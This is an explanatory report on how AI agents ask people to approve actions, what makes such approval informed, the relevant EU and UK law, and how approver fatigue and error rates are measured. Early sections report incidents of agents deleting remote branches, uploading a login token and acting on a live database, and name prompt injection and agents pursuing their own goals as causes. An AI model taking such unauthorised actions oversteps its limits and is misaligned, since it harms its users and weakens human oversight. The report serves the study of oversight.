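# Informed and Reflexive Approval of AI Agents' Actions

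## How AI agents ask for approval

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by operating other software. It may search an inbox, edit files, run commands or make a payment, and it chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the term for systems in which a language model works with ordinary software to call and execute external tools. Because an agent's steps have effects outside the conversation, many agents stop before some of them and ask a person, the approver, for permission. The approval request is the screen or message in which the agent asks for a yes or no, and the disclosure is the information in that request about the planned action and its effects.

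Developers build in this pause because agents sometimes go further than their users want. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists cases from its incident log in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Agents deleted code branches on a remote server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to run changes against a live database. Anthropic sees four possible causes of a dangerous action. The agent may understand the goal but take steps that nobody authorised, misjudge how far an action's effects extend, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own.

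### One request from start to finish

In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. After several steps, the agent writes a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor.

A language model produces text and cannot send anything by itself. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured message with the name of a tool and the inputs, or arguments, for it. The software around the model reads the message and runs the tool. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard under which each tool has a name, a description and a definition of the inputs it accepts. A sample call on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog consists of a tool name, "search", and one argument, the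 word "otters". In the same form, with labels invented for illustration, the invoice request would look like this:

```
{"name": "send_email",
 "arguments": {"to": "external auditor", "attachment": "report.csv"}}
```

At this point no email has left. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's software kit, sets out what happens next. The software first checks whether this call needs approval. A developer can mark a tool as always needing it, or supply a rule that decides call by call. One sample rule in the guide holds back an email only if the subject line contains the word "refund", and under that rule report.csv would normally go out without any question. If the call does need approval, the software looks for a decision already on record. Finding none, it pauses the agent and passes the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments to the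 application, which shows them to the approver. With the guide's sample program, the approver of the invoice request would see a single line:

```
Approve send_email with {"to": "external auditor", "attachment": "report.csv"}? [y/N]
```

Only "y" or "yes" counts as approval here, so pressing Enter alone counts as a refusal. Commercial products use menus or buttons, often with more than two choices. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks before running a command, the choices in some settings include "Yes, and switch to auto mode". This approves the command and hands later decisions to an automated reviewer.

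If the approver says yes, the agent resumes where it stopped. The email tool runs with the arguments shown, and the auditor receives the file. In OpenAI's kit, an ordinary approval covers only that call, which the software tracks by an identification number, so a second email would need a second yes. The developer can also make the answer apply to every later call to the same tool in that run. After a yes of this kind, another email with a different attachment and recipient would go out without the agent asking again. If the approver says no, the agent resumes without running the email tool. The software can store a paused run and reload it later, so the approver may answer long after the agent asked.

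The approval screen determines how much the approver knows when deciding. Hossain and colleagues built four screens for their experiment. The first shows a short description of the action, and the second adds the exact arguments. The third adds the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent has done. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contains the same facts as the log but combines the relevant ones into one statement of what sending report.csv would do. The choice of screen matters in this case because report.csv contains raw invoice rows, which the user had ruled out, and the first two screens don't show this.

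### How requests differ

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) has the fullest catalogue of approval designs. It covers 59 academic papers, 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and 26 security add-ons, as of April 2026. Of the 21 systems, 15 ask a person for approval while the agent is running, 16 let people set limits in advance on the files, networks or tools an agent can reach, and 14 let them write rules for its behaviour. Mature products usually combine all three. The survey relies largely on public documentation, and it records whether a product offers approval requests but not how often users see them. Since April, Claude Code has begun using an automated reviewer in place of most approval requests unless the user chooses otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

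Wang and colleagues sort approval requests along six dimensions. The right-hand column places the invoice request, in its plainest version, on each.

| Dimension | Forms in the survey | The invoice request |
|---|---|---|
| Object of approval | A single command or tool call, a batch of related actions, a plan, a change to a file, a wider permission | One tool call |
| Granularity | Per command, per tool, per plan or checkpoint, per session, or varying with risk | This call only |
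| Trigger | Every action, a step outside a protected area, high estimated risk, a match with a list of dangerous patterns, the user's own rules, low confidence on the agent's part | An action with external consequences |
| Response options | Allow or deny, allow and remember, edit first, approve with comments, graded levels of permission | Allow or deny |
| Measures against fatigue | Remembered approvals, a protected area where no approval is necessary, screening by risk, approval of whole plans, one grant per session, no requests at all | None |
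| Information shown | A bare question, the raw command, the command with an explanation of its risk, a before-and-after comparison, an outline plan, a summary that expands | A short description |

A request's object, which is what it shows the approver, is easy to confuse with its granularity, which is how many actions the answer covers. A request may show one command and offer an "always allow" button, so that the approver sees a single action but decides about a whole class of them. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on such a button expands what the agent can do without asking, and that few products help users reduce it again.

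The trigger determines which actions reach a person. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, runs by default in a sandbox, an enclosure enforced by the computer's operating system. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox typically confines the agent to its working folder, with network access off. Within this setup, Codex has three common approval settings. It can ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never ask. The same command may therefore require approval on one person's machine but not on another's. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common order of checks in which rules that forbid actions apply first, then rules that allow them, and a person is asked only about actions that neither covers. They propose classifying actions by whether they can be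 undone and how much damage a mistake would do. For example, an email to an outside auditor is hard to undo, and the damage it could do depends on the attachment.

An approver's response options limit what they can do about a doubt. If the only options are to allow or deny, someone who suspects that an email has the wrong attachment can only block the email. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the approver change an action's arguments before approving it, so the same person could replace the attachment with a file of totals.

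Products differ most in the information they show. In the survey, the default request in Manus, a general-purpose agent, is close to a bare "Allow this action?", while Claude Code shows the raw command, which programmers can usually judge but other people often cannot. The Model Context Protocol recommends that software show users a tool's inputs before the call, to guard against data leaks, but developers can ignore this. Wang and colleagues also found that requests to approve file changes and whole plans show the most detail. Requests about single commands, by far the most common kind, tend to show one line of text.

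### Actions, plans and finished results

The invoice request concerns one action just before it happens, but the approver could instead have decided earlier, on the agent's plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores, and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the user's source files until someone approves. The approver then has three main options: approve and let the automated reviewer take over, approve but check each edit by hand, or send the agent back to keep planning. The approver therefore judges the plan and also decides how closely anyone will watch its execution. A plan for the invoice task might read "compare the invoices, calculate totals, write a report, send it to the auditor". An approver could judge whether those are the right steps but could not check the contents of report.csv, which would not exist yet.

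An agent can also ask for approval after it finishes the work. Devin, another programming agent, asks for approval of its plan and later submits its completed code as a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes that a person reviews before they enter the main project. Claude Code has a mode that lets users inspect all the edits afterwards instead of approving them one at a time. The mode also lets the agent delete files inside the working folder without asking. Reviewing afterwards is a safeguard only if the reviewer can still reverse or withhold the work. In the invoice example, the agent would draft the email, and the user could open the attachment before sending it.

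### Approving for oneself and for an organisation

In the simplest case, the approver is the person who set the task. They know what they asked for, and if they remember saying "summary totals only", they can check the request against that instruction. In many approvals inside organisations, the approver is someone else. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a customer-support agent that cancels orders. The customer asks for the cancellation, but the business decides whether the tool may run, and an employee who reviews the request may have seen none of the conversation. Michael and Roesner give a reason to separate the requester from the approver: a customer-service agent works for many people with conflicting aims, and a customer could use it to do harm if their wishes alone determined its permissions.

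Organisational approval can also be slow. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers developers an approval step for tasks such as expense claims, and this step can wait months for an answer without keeping the agent running. Employees may have little say over which requests they receive, since administrators can fix the settings for everyone. Even when the software pauses for approval, the decision may not come from a person. OpenAI's guide allows "a person or policy" to decide, and its sample code for cancelling an order prints "Approval required" and then approves the request itself.

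### Two possible errors

An approver can allow a request they should have refused, or refuse a harmless one. Hossain and colleagues measure both errors. The unsafe approval rate is the percentage of requests breaking the user's instructions that are approved, and the legitimate approval rate is the percentage of acceptable requests that are approved. A perfect approver scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second. Neither rate means much alone, because someone who allows everything scores 100% on both and someone who refuses everything scores 0% on both. An approval screen could, for example, eliminate unsafe approvals by frightening people into refusing every request. Anthropic evaluates its automated reviewer in the same way, using false negatives (dangerous actions let through) and false positives (harmless actions blocked).

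The overall share of requests that people approve is a poor substitute for these two rates. Anthropic puts that share at 97% for single permission requests in Claude Code. Suppose five of 100 requests are unsafe and an approver refuses three, which also gives a share of 97%. If all three refused requests are unsafe, the unsafe approval rate is 40% and the approver has blocked no harmless requests. If all three are harmless, the unsafe approval rate is 100%.

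An approval step is useful to the extent that people approve the requests they should and refuse the ones they shouldn't. Someone who agrees to send report.csv may understand what will leave the company, or may be pressing the button out of habit. It also matters how many such requests one person can judge carefully, and whether different wording, a different layout or fewer interruptions would change the answer.

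## What makes an approval informed

An approver who works out what report.csv contains and one who types "y" out of habit leave the same record in the software. Medicine has long had a similar problem, because a signature on a consent form looks the same whether or not the patient understood the operation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, informed consent became the dominant doctrine in clinical practice during the twentieth century and replaced a culture in which patients trusted the doctor to know best. Philosophers and courts have since worked out in some detail what a patient must know, and be free to do, before a signature counts as a decision.

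### Two senses of consent

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book on the subject, the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two meanings. One is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and largely free of control by others. The other is effective consent, which is any consent that satisfies the rules of the institution asking for it. Those rules might require a signature, a witness, a list of disclosures or a day's wait before the procedure.

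Autonomous authorisation and effective consent can each occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old who gives a kidney to her twin after long discussions with friends and the transplant team, in a state where people cannot consent to surgery until they are 21. Carol has authorised the operation autonomously, but her consent is not effective. Faden and Beauchamp's example of the reverse is a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient who signed did not. A patient who had been told nothing could also give valid consent if a reasonable person would have agreed if informed.

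Approval software works like the North Carolina statute, but with a simpler rule. In OpenAI's sample program, every "y" is an effective approval, whether or not anyone read the line above it. Someone who types "y" without knowing that report.csv holds raw invoice rows has given an effective approval, but has not authorised the release of those rows in the autonomous sense. An employee may also be in Carol's position, having read the whole file and having good reason to send it, but lacking the system permission to approve outgoing email.

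Authorising an action also differs from going along with it. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders assents to treatment without authorising it, and Faden and Beauchamp compare such a patient to a child who submits to a punishment at school. A person who authorises an action knowingly uses their own right or power to permit someone else to act, and takes on some responsibility for the result. An approver who sees the request as a notice to dismiss so the agent can continue is therefore assenting at most. Informed permission can still be broad. A patient may autonomously leave every medical decision to a physician, and a user may give an informed approval by pressing "always allow", as long as they understand how many future actions the button covers.

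Faden and Beauchamp reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, though they accept that the concept could extend to any substantially autonomous authorisation, such as withdrawing money from a bank account or hiring an agent. A patient agrees to something that will happen to their own body, whereas the approver of the AI agent's invoice email is deciding what happens to information about suppliers, who have no say. An informed approval shows that the approver made a real decision, but not that they were entitled to make it on the suppliers' behalf.

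Some critics call informed consent a legal fiction, because the law treats anyone who gives valid consent as having decided autonomously, even if they did not. *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* presents the two-sense analysis as an attempt to rescue the legal doctrine from this charge, and argues that the two senses cannot be separated so cleanly. The dispute matters in practice for approval logs. A company that uses "y" only as a switch to release a tool call assumes nothing about the approver's mind, but if it later produces the log as proof that an employee considered the email and accepted the risk, it assumes an autonomous authorisation that the log cannot establish.

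### Which facts matter

Doctors cannot tell a patient everything, so the law needs a test for what they must disclose. In *Sidaway* (1985), the House of Lords rejected the claim of a woman who became paralysed after spinal surgery. Her surgeon had not mentioned that risk, which was below 1%. The UK Supreme Court took a different approach in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and short, and her obstetrician had not told her of a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The shoulders did get stuck, and her son was born with severe disabilities.

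The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. The judges refused to reduce the test to a percentage, since a small chance of grave injury may matter more than a large chance of a trivial one. They also warned doctors against bombarding patients with technical detail and against routinely demanding a signature.

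Under both halves of the test, the material fact in the invoice case is that a file of raw invoice rows was about to leave the company. A reasonable business would want to know this. This user had also asked the agent to send only summary totals, so the agent had reason to know that the difference mattered to them. That instruction is evidence of what is material to the user, which a doctor meeting a new patient seldom has. Under the same test, the approval screen can leave out the call's identification number. The one-line request to send report.csv is accurate, but it doesn't tell the user that the file contains raw invoice rows.

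*Montgomery* concerns the doctor's duty to disclose, but autonomous authorisation depends on what the patient understands. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician who undergoes a familiar procedure can give informed consent without any disclosure. Similarly, a user who compiled report.csv personally would need no description of it. Disclosure can help everyone else understand, but they may still misunderstand what they are told.

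### What the approver has to understand

Under these standards, a person approving an agent's action must understand exactly what the action is, how it fits the instruction, what it will cause, whether anyone can undo it, and what remains unknown.

The exact action includes more than the name of the tool. Sending a file means sending its contents, so someone who knows only that report.csv will go to "external auditor" doesn't know what information will be sent or to which address. The arguments of a tool call may show the address but not the file's contents, as they do here.

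It is harder to see whether the email fits the instruction, because the request for totals and the raw rows entered the task at different steps. The user wanted a report sent to the auditor, so the final step doesn't look wrong on its own. This is a cumulative violation, a breach that someone can see only by comparing the pending action with earlier steps. A user who remembers the instruction still needs to know about the raw rows, and an employee who approves on someone else's behalf may not know about either.

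An informed approver knows the consequences a reasonable person would weigh. If an agent proposes to email an auditor details of individual suppliers, for example, the approver needs to know that this might break the company's promise of confidentiality to those suppliers. The approver doesn't need to follow every later effect, but "an email will be sent" describes only the operation, not its effect on anyone.

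An approver should take more care over actions that are hard to reverse. Once the auditor's mail server has accepted the message, the company can ask for its deletion but can't enforce it. Saving a draft is easy to undo, so an approver could reasonably allow it after only a glance.

Unknowns are the easiest item to leave out, because a request that mentions no doubts reads as though there were none. In the invoice case, the agent may never have checked the finished file against the instruction. An approver who knew that could open the file or ask for a check. They could also accept the uncertainty and still give informed approval, provided they knew about it. Faden and Beauchamp require substantial rather than full understanding, because almost nobody would ever give informed consent if full understanding were required.

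An approver who knows what the action is also needs time, competence and freedom to refuse. The invoice approver needs at least enough time to open the attachment and compare it with the instruction, and anyone can check only a limited number of requests this way in a day. Faden and Beauchamp define competence as the ability to perform a particular task. It comes in degrees and can vary from one hour to the next. An accountant who would spot raw invoice rows immediately may be unable to judge a shell command that deletes a folder, so it makes little sense to certify someone as a competent approver in general.

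The sample program gives the approver formal freedom to refuse by treating the Enter key as a no. Practical freedom depends on the consequences of refusing. Suppose the auditor's deadline is in ten minutes, the approver cannot edit the attachment, and a manager counts every blocked task as a delay. The approver can still press "n", but is under strong pressure to press "y". A button to replace the file would relieve much of that pressure.

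### The objection that disclosure rarely informs

Filling these gaps with a longer and better request would be a form of disclosure, a remedy that two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argued against in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They examine laws that require an expert party, such as a lender or a hospital, to give information to a non-expert who then chooses. They argue that this technique fails so regularly that lawmakers should stop relying on it.

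Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers identify the right facts, the expert party assembles and presents them, and the recipient notices the disclosure, reads it, understands it, remembers it and uses it well. They think failures at these steps are normal. Many people do not want to make the decision and look for advice instead of data. Plain wording helps only a little, because it does not make a complicated choice simpler. Each disclosure also competes for attention with all the others a person receives. When disclosure fails, lawmakers tend to require more of it, since new mandates cost the public budget little and few people oppose them. The expert party also gains some protection from complaints, because it can point to the form.

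Agent developers could easily repeat this pattern by adding another line to the request after every incident. Approval requests have some advantages over a mortgage form. They concern one pending action, they arrive at the moment of decision, and the approver has often written the instruction that the action is meant to carry out. But a busy agent can ask for approval many times in an afternoon, whereas people sign few mortgages, so accumulation may be a worse problem for agents.

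Richard Craswell replied to the general critique in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013), arguing that disclosure can succeed even when most consumers understand no more than before, if it changes what sellers offer. An equivalent rule for agents would require every request to state what any attachment contains. To comply, a developer would have to make the agent inspect the file, and the agent might find the raw rows before anyone saw the request.

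There is also evidence that well-prepared information can help people understand a choice. In *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review of randomised trials, Stacey and colleagues found that decision aids raised patients' scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100 compared with usual care. Experts prepare these aids in advance, and each aid sets out the options for one important choice. An agent has to write its request on the spot, for an action that perhaps nobody foresaw, so a developer can't assume a similar gain, though one is possible.

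The critique is strongest against the inference that approvers knew something because they were told it. It is much weaker against a standard based on understanding, which disclosure was only ever supposed to serve. The designer of an approval screen therefore needs evidence that approvers took in the material facts, and displaying those facts is not that evidence.

### The legal tests

EU and UK law covers some approvals of agents' actions but leaves out many others. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. An agent that only reconciles invoices would normally fall outside this category. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be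 able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

These duties don't apply yet. Under the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which concerns regulated products. Systems already on the market before those dates will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of existing systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

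Article 14 overlaps with the conditions for an informed approval, but it concerns what overseers are able to do with a system in general and doesn't require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A provider also can't avoid the rules by adding an approver. The law firm Arthur Cox, summarising the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, explains that a high-risk system must have human oversight to comply and is still classed as high-risk when it does.

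Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The restriction does not cover human decisions, so organisations have a reason to put a person at the end of an automated process and call the result human. Regulators have long tried to prevent this. In 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) summarised its own and European guidance as requiring reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation, to have the authority and competence to go against it, and not to apply it routinely.

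The Dutch Data Protection Authority has since gone into more detail. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on European guidelines, research, court decisions and its staff's experience. The guidance it published in July 2025 requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This implies that someone who sees only what an agent chose to display may be poorly placed to intervene when asked to approve its request.

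In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported that the same authority had fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber has appealed. *Automated decisions*, from the French regulator CNIL, emphasises that the authority found no human intervention at all, so the case does not settle how much involvement is enough. The GDPR may also change, because the Council of the EU has agreed its position for negotiations on a reform, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

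Since February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must be able to exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate is not meaningfully involved.

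The ICO illustrates this with a recruiting manager who sees each candidate's answers alongside a red, amber or green score. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but reads the green candidates' answers and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. Because the same manager using the same screen may be meaningfully involved in some decisions but not others, an approver's training and job title are weak evidence of whether a particular approval was informed.

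UK employers may choose between involving a person meaningfully in every decision and automating openly with legal safeguards. A token approver satisfies neither option. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, quotes the regulator, the ICO, describing the new regime as a "right of challenge with safeguards" rather than a prohibition with exceptions. The detailed guidance is less settled than the statute. The ICO issued *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as a draft in March, and the consultation closed on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gave summer 2026 as the expected date for the final version and 2027 as the earliest for a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account.

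### Who takes the blame

Approving an agent's action gives the agent permission and also shifts responsibility to the approver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

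During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a light on the control panel went out when the system signalled a relief valve to close. Operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. Many accounts blamed the operators, although the panel had shown them only the command and not the state of the valve. An approver who sees "send_email" and a file name is in a similar position, because the screen shows the command but not the contents of the file, which the approver needs to judge the action.

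On Faden and Beauchamp's analysis, someone who authorises an action takes on responsibility for its consequences only if they understood what they were authorising and the other party carries it out without negligence. If the agent put the wrong data in report.csv and the request concealed it, neither condition holds. But Elish's argument is no excuse for an approver who had the instruction, the file and plenty of time and still didn't look, because they had real control and chose not to use it.

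Regulators also resist the idea that a person's approval relieves an organisation of responsibility. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a person to a process does not ensure better outcomes and should not deflect accountability for the system's decisions. In October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, quotes its director of technology regulation as saying that agents' autonomy does not excuse poor compliance, and adds that under UK data protection law the business using the agent is mainly responsible.

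### Measuring whether approvals are informed

The overall approval rate is a poor guide to whether approvals were informed, especially when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and the approver allows 970. The 30 refusals could include all 10 dangerous requests or none of them.

| Approver | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Share approved | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
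|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches all ten | 10 | 20 | 97% | 0% | 98.0% |
| Catches five | 5 | 25 | 97% | 50% | 97.5% |
| Catches none | 0 | 30 | 97% | 100% | 97.0% |

Let U be the unsafe approval rate, L the legitimate approval rate and p the proportion of requests that are dangerous. The overall share approved, A, is then:

```
A = p × U + (1 − p) × L
```

If 1% of requests are harmful and an approver approves 97% of all requests, the approval rate for harmful requests could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, while the rate for harmless requests would vary by only about one percentage point. The overall approval rate mostly reflects how the approver treats harmless requests, because nearly all requests are harmless.

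The gap between L and U is more useful. It is 98 points for the approver who catches everything. For someone who refuses 3% of requests at random, both rates average 97% and the gap averages zero, because the answers don't depend on the danger.

Calculating either rate requires knowing which requests should have been refused, and ordinary logs don't record that. A company can have experts examine a sample afterwards, or plant test requests whose actions never run. Estimates based on few dangerous requests are unreliable. For example, an approver who would miss a quarter of them in the long run has about a 6% chance of catching ten in a row. Researchers can include more dangerous requests to get more precise estimates, but approvers who see them often may become more watchful than they would be at work.

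Good rates do not prove understanding either. A user who refuses every email with an attachment would stop report.csv for reasons unrelated to their instruction, and would miss the same rows pasted into the body of a message. An informed approval can also count as unsafe under the original instruction, as when a user reads the file, decides that the auditor should have the raw rows after all, and approves.

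Comprehension therefore has to be measured separately. Before approvers learn the outcome, a researcher can ask them what the auditor would receive, whether that matches the instruction, whether anyone could get it back and what the agent has not checked. Their answers will depend partly on what the request shows. A researcher can also change one material fact and keep everything else the same. For example, half the approvers could get a request to send a report.csv that contains totals, and the other half a request to send one that contains raw rows. If both groups approve equally often, the file's contents are not affecting their decisions.

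Faden and Beauchamp offer a way to compare whole approval procedures. They see no rational way to set a minimum percentage of consents that must be autonomous. Other things being equal, they prefer rules that produce more autonomous authorisations, accept fewer non-autonomous consents, and reject fewer autonomous ones. By this test, approving an action without thought is an error even if the action turns out to be harmless, so a procedure can have a low unsafe approval rate and still collect many reflexive approvals. Faden and Beauchamp also allow institutions to weigh cost and efficiency, but expect anyone who departs from the autonomous standard to justify it.

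Finally, an informed approver should know how far to trust their own judgement. Researchers can test this by asking approvers how likely each action is to be acceptable and comparing the answers with the facts. An approver is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the requests they rate 80% likely to be acceptable actually are. Someone who is 95% sure that report.csv contains only totals has little reason to open it, but someone who is only 60% sure has good reason to. Calibration has to be read alongside the other measures. In the example of 1,000 requests, someone who reads nothing and rates every action 99% likely to be acceptable is perfectly calibrated, yet approves all ten dangerous ones.

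## How much an approver can review

An approver who opens report.csv and compares it with the original instruction cannot spend the same minute on the next request. The time that reviewing takes up is simple to calculate:

```
minutes of review per hour = requests per hour × seconds per request ÷ 60
```

Two experiments give plausible figures for how long an approver spends on each request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people allowed or denied each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. They spent 142.1 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds per action. Hossain and colleagues recorded a median of about 33 seconds per request with the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which displays much more information. If an agent makes 60 requests an hour, reviewing them takes about 8 minutes of that hour at the faster pace and 33 minutes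 at the slower one.

| Requests per hour | Review time at 8 seconds each | Review time at 33 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 60 | 8 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 120 | 16 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 360 | 48 minutes | 198 minutes |

These estimates are probably low. Participants in both experiments had nothing to do except review actions, whereas someone at work also has to interrupt another task and return to it. The 33 seconds is a median, but the total time depends on the average, which a few very slow decisions can push well above the median. Participants were unreliable at both paces, allowing about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task in Yan's experiment and 24% of the forbidden ones in Hossain and colleagues'.

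Some users give up review altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents' trouble with files, 80 of which involve automatic approval. In some of these reports, users had switched on a "YOLO mode", which allows every action without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Answering 300 prompts would take 40 minutes at 8 seconds each and 2 hours 45 minutes at 33 seconds each.

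### Reading and checking

Reading speed sets a minimum time for reviewing each request. Marc Brysbaert, who combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a person reads about 32 words in 8 seconds and about 130 in 33 seconds. An approver could easily read the one-line request to send report.csv in 8 seconds, but not the user's instruction and a log of a dozen earlier steps, even without stopping to compare them.

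Checking code is far slower. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed records from programmers who logged their own defects and review times. They found that reviewing 200 lines an hour or fewer was effective, though reviewers still caught only a little over half of the defects. At 200 lines an hour, each line gets 18 seconds, so a 40-line change takes 12 minutes, and an approver who decides in 33 seconds has time to check fewer than two lines. But many approvals don't need a full search for defects. For example, a programmer can see in a moment that a command deletes the wrong folder.

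The length of a request is also a poor guide to how much work it takes to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The prompt looks routine and takes a second to read, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. If the script has 200 lines, a careful review takes an hour. Prompts that gave users too little information contributed to 31 of the 290 reports.

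### Attention over a long watch

Allowing more time per request solves only part of the problem, because people get worse at spotting occasional signals the longer they watch for them. During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

In Mackworth's Clock Test, participants watched a pointer move around a blank white face, one step every second, and reported each time it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, according to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that participants' accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same pattern, which psychologists call the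 vigilance decrement. Performance usually stops falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss comes in the first 15.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such tasks, separates two possible reasons for the decline. People may become less able to tell signals from non-signals, or they may become more reluctant to report a signal. For an approver, reporting a signal means refusing a request. With U and L again standing for the unsafe and legitimate approval rates, the usual measure of the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart is:

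```
d′ = z(L) − z(U)
```

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose an approver starts the morning with U at 20% and L at 90%, which gives a d′ of 2.1. An hour later, U has risen to 40%. If the approver is just as discerning but more willing to approve, L will have risen to about 97%, because they now approve more harmless requests too. If L is still 90%, d′ has fallen to 1.5 and the approver has become worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. A company that tracks only the dangerous requests that get through cannot distinguish the two cases.

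Psychologists still disagree about which reason matters more. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to 1963, when one team attributed the decline to reluctance to report signals and another to a loss of sensitivity to them. Recent work has cast doubt on the loss of sensitivity. People may also stop paying attention for a while, which would make them both miss signals and raise fewer false alarms. A more detailed request is unlikely to regain the attention of an approver whose mind has wandered.

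The remedies are better established than the cause. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Feedback on performance and an interruption by telephone also helped. Telling people in advance that an aircraft was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals made no difference. Reminding approvers how dangerous an agent's mistakes can be probably won't help much on its own either.

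According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people detect signals more slowly and less accurately when uneventful items arrive faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. An agent that asks about every trivial file edit may therefore reduce the approver's chance of catching a bad email, as well as taking up their time. However, 5 items a minute counted as slow in the laboratory and 30 as fast, and most agents make requests much less often than that.

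### Rare dangers

Unlike a skip of Mackworth's pointer, an approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments, in which the signal soon disappears, and medical screening, in which the image remains until the radiologist moves on. Mackworth's results apply most directly to someone who watches an agent's activity scroll past. Someone who answers separate requests is more like a radiologist, who has a different difficulty because what they are looking for is rarely there.

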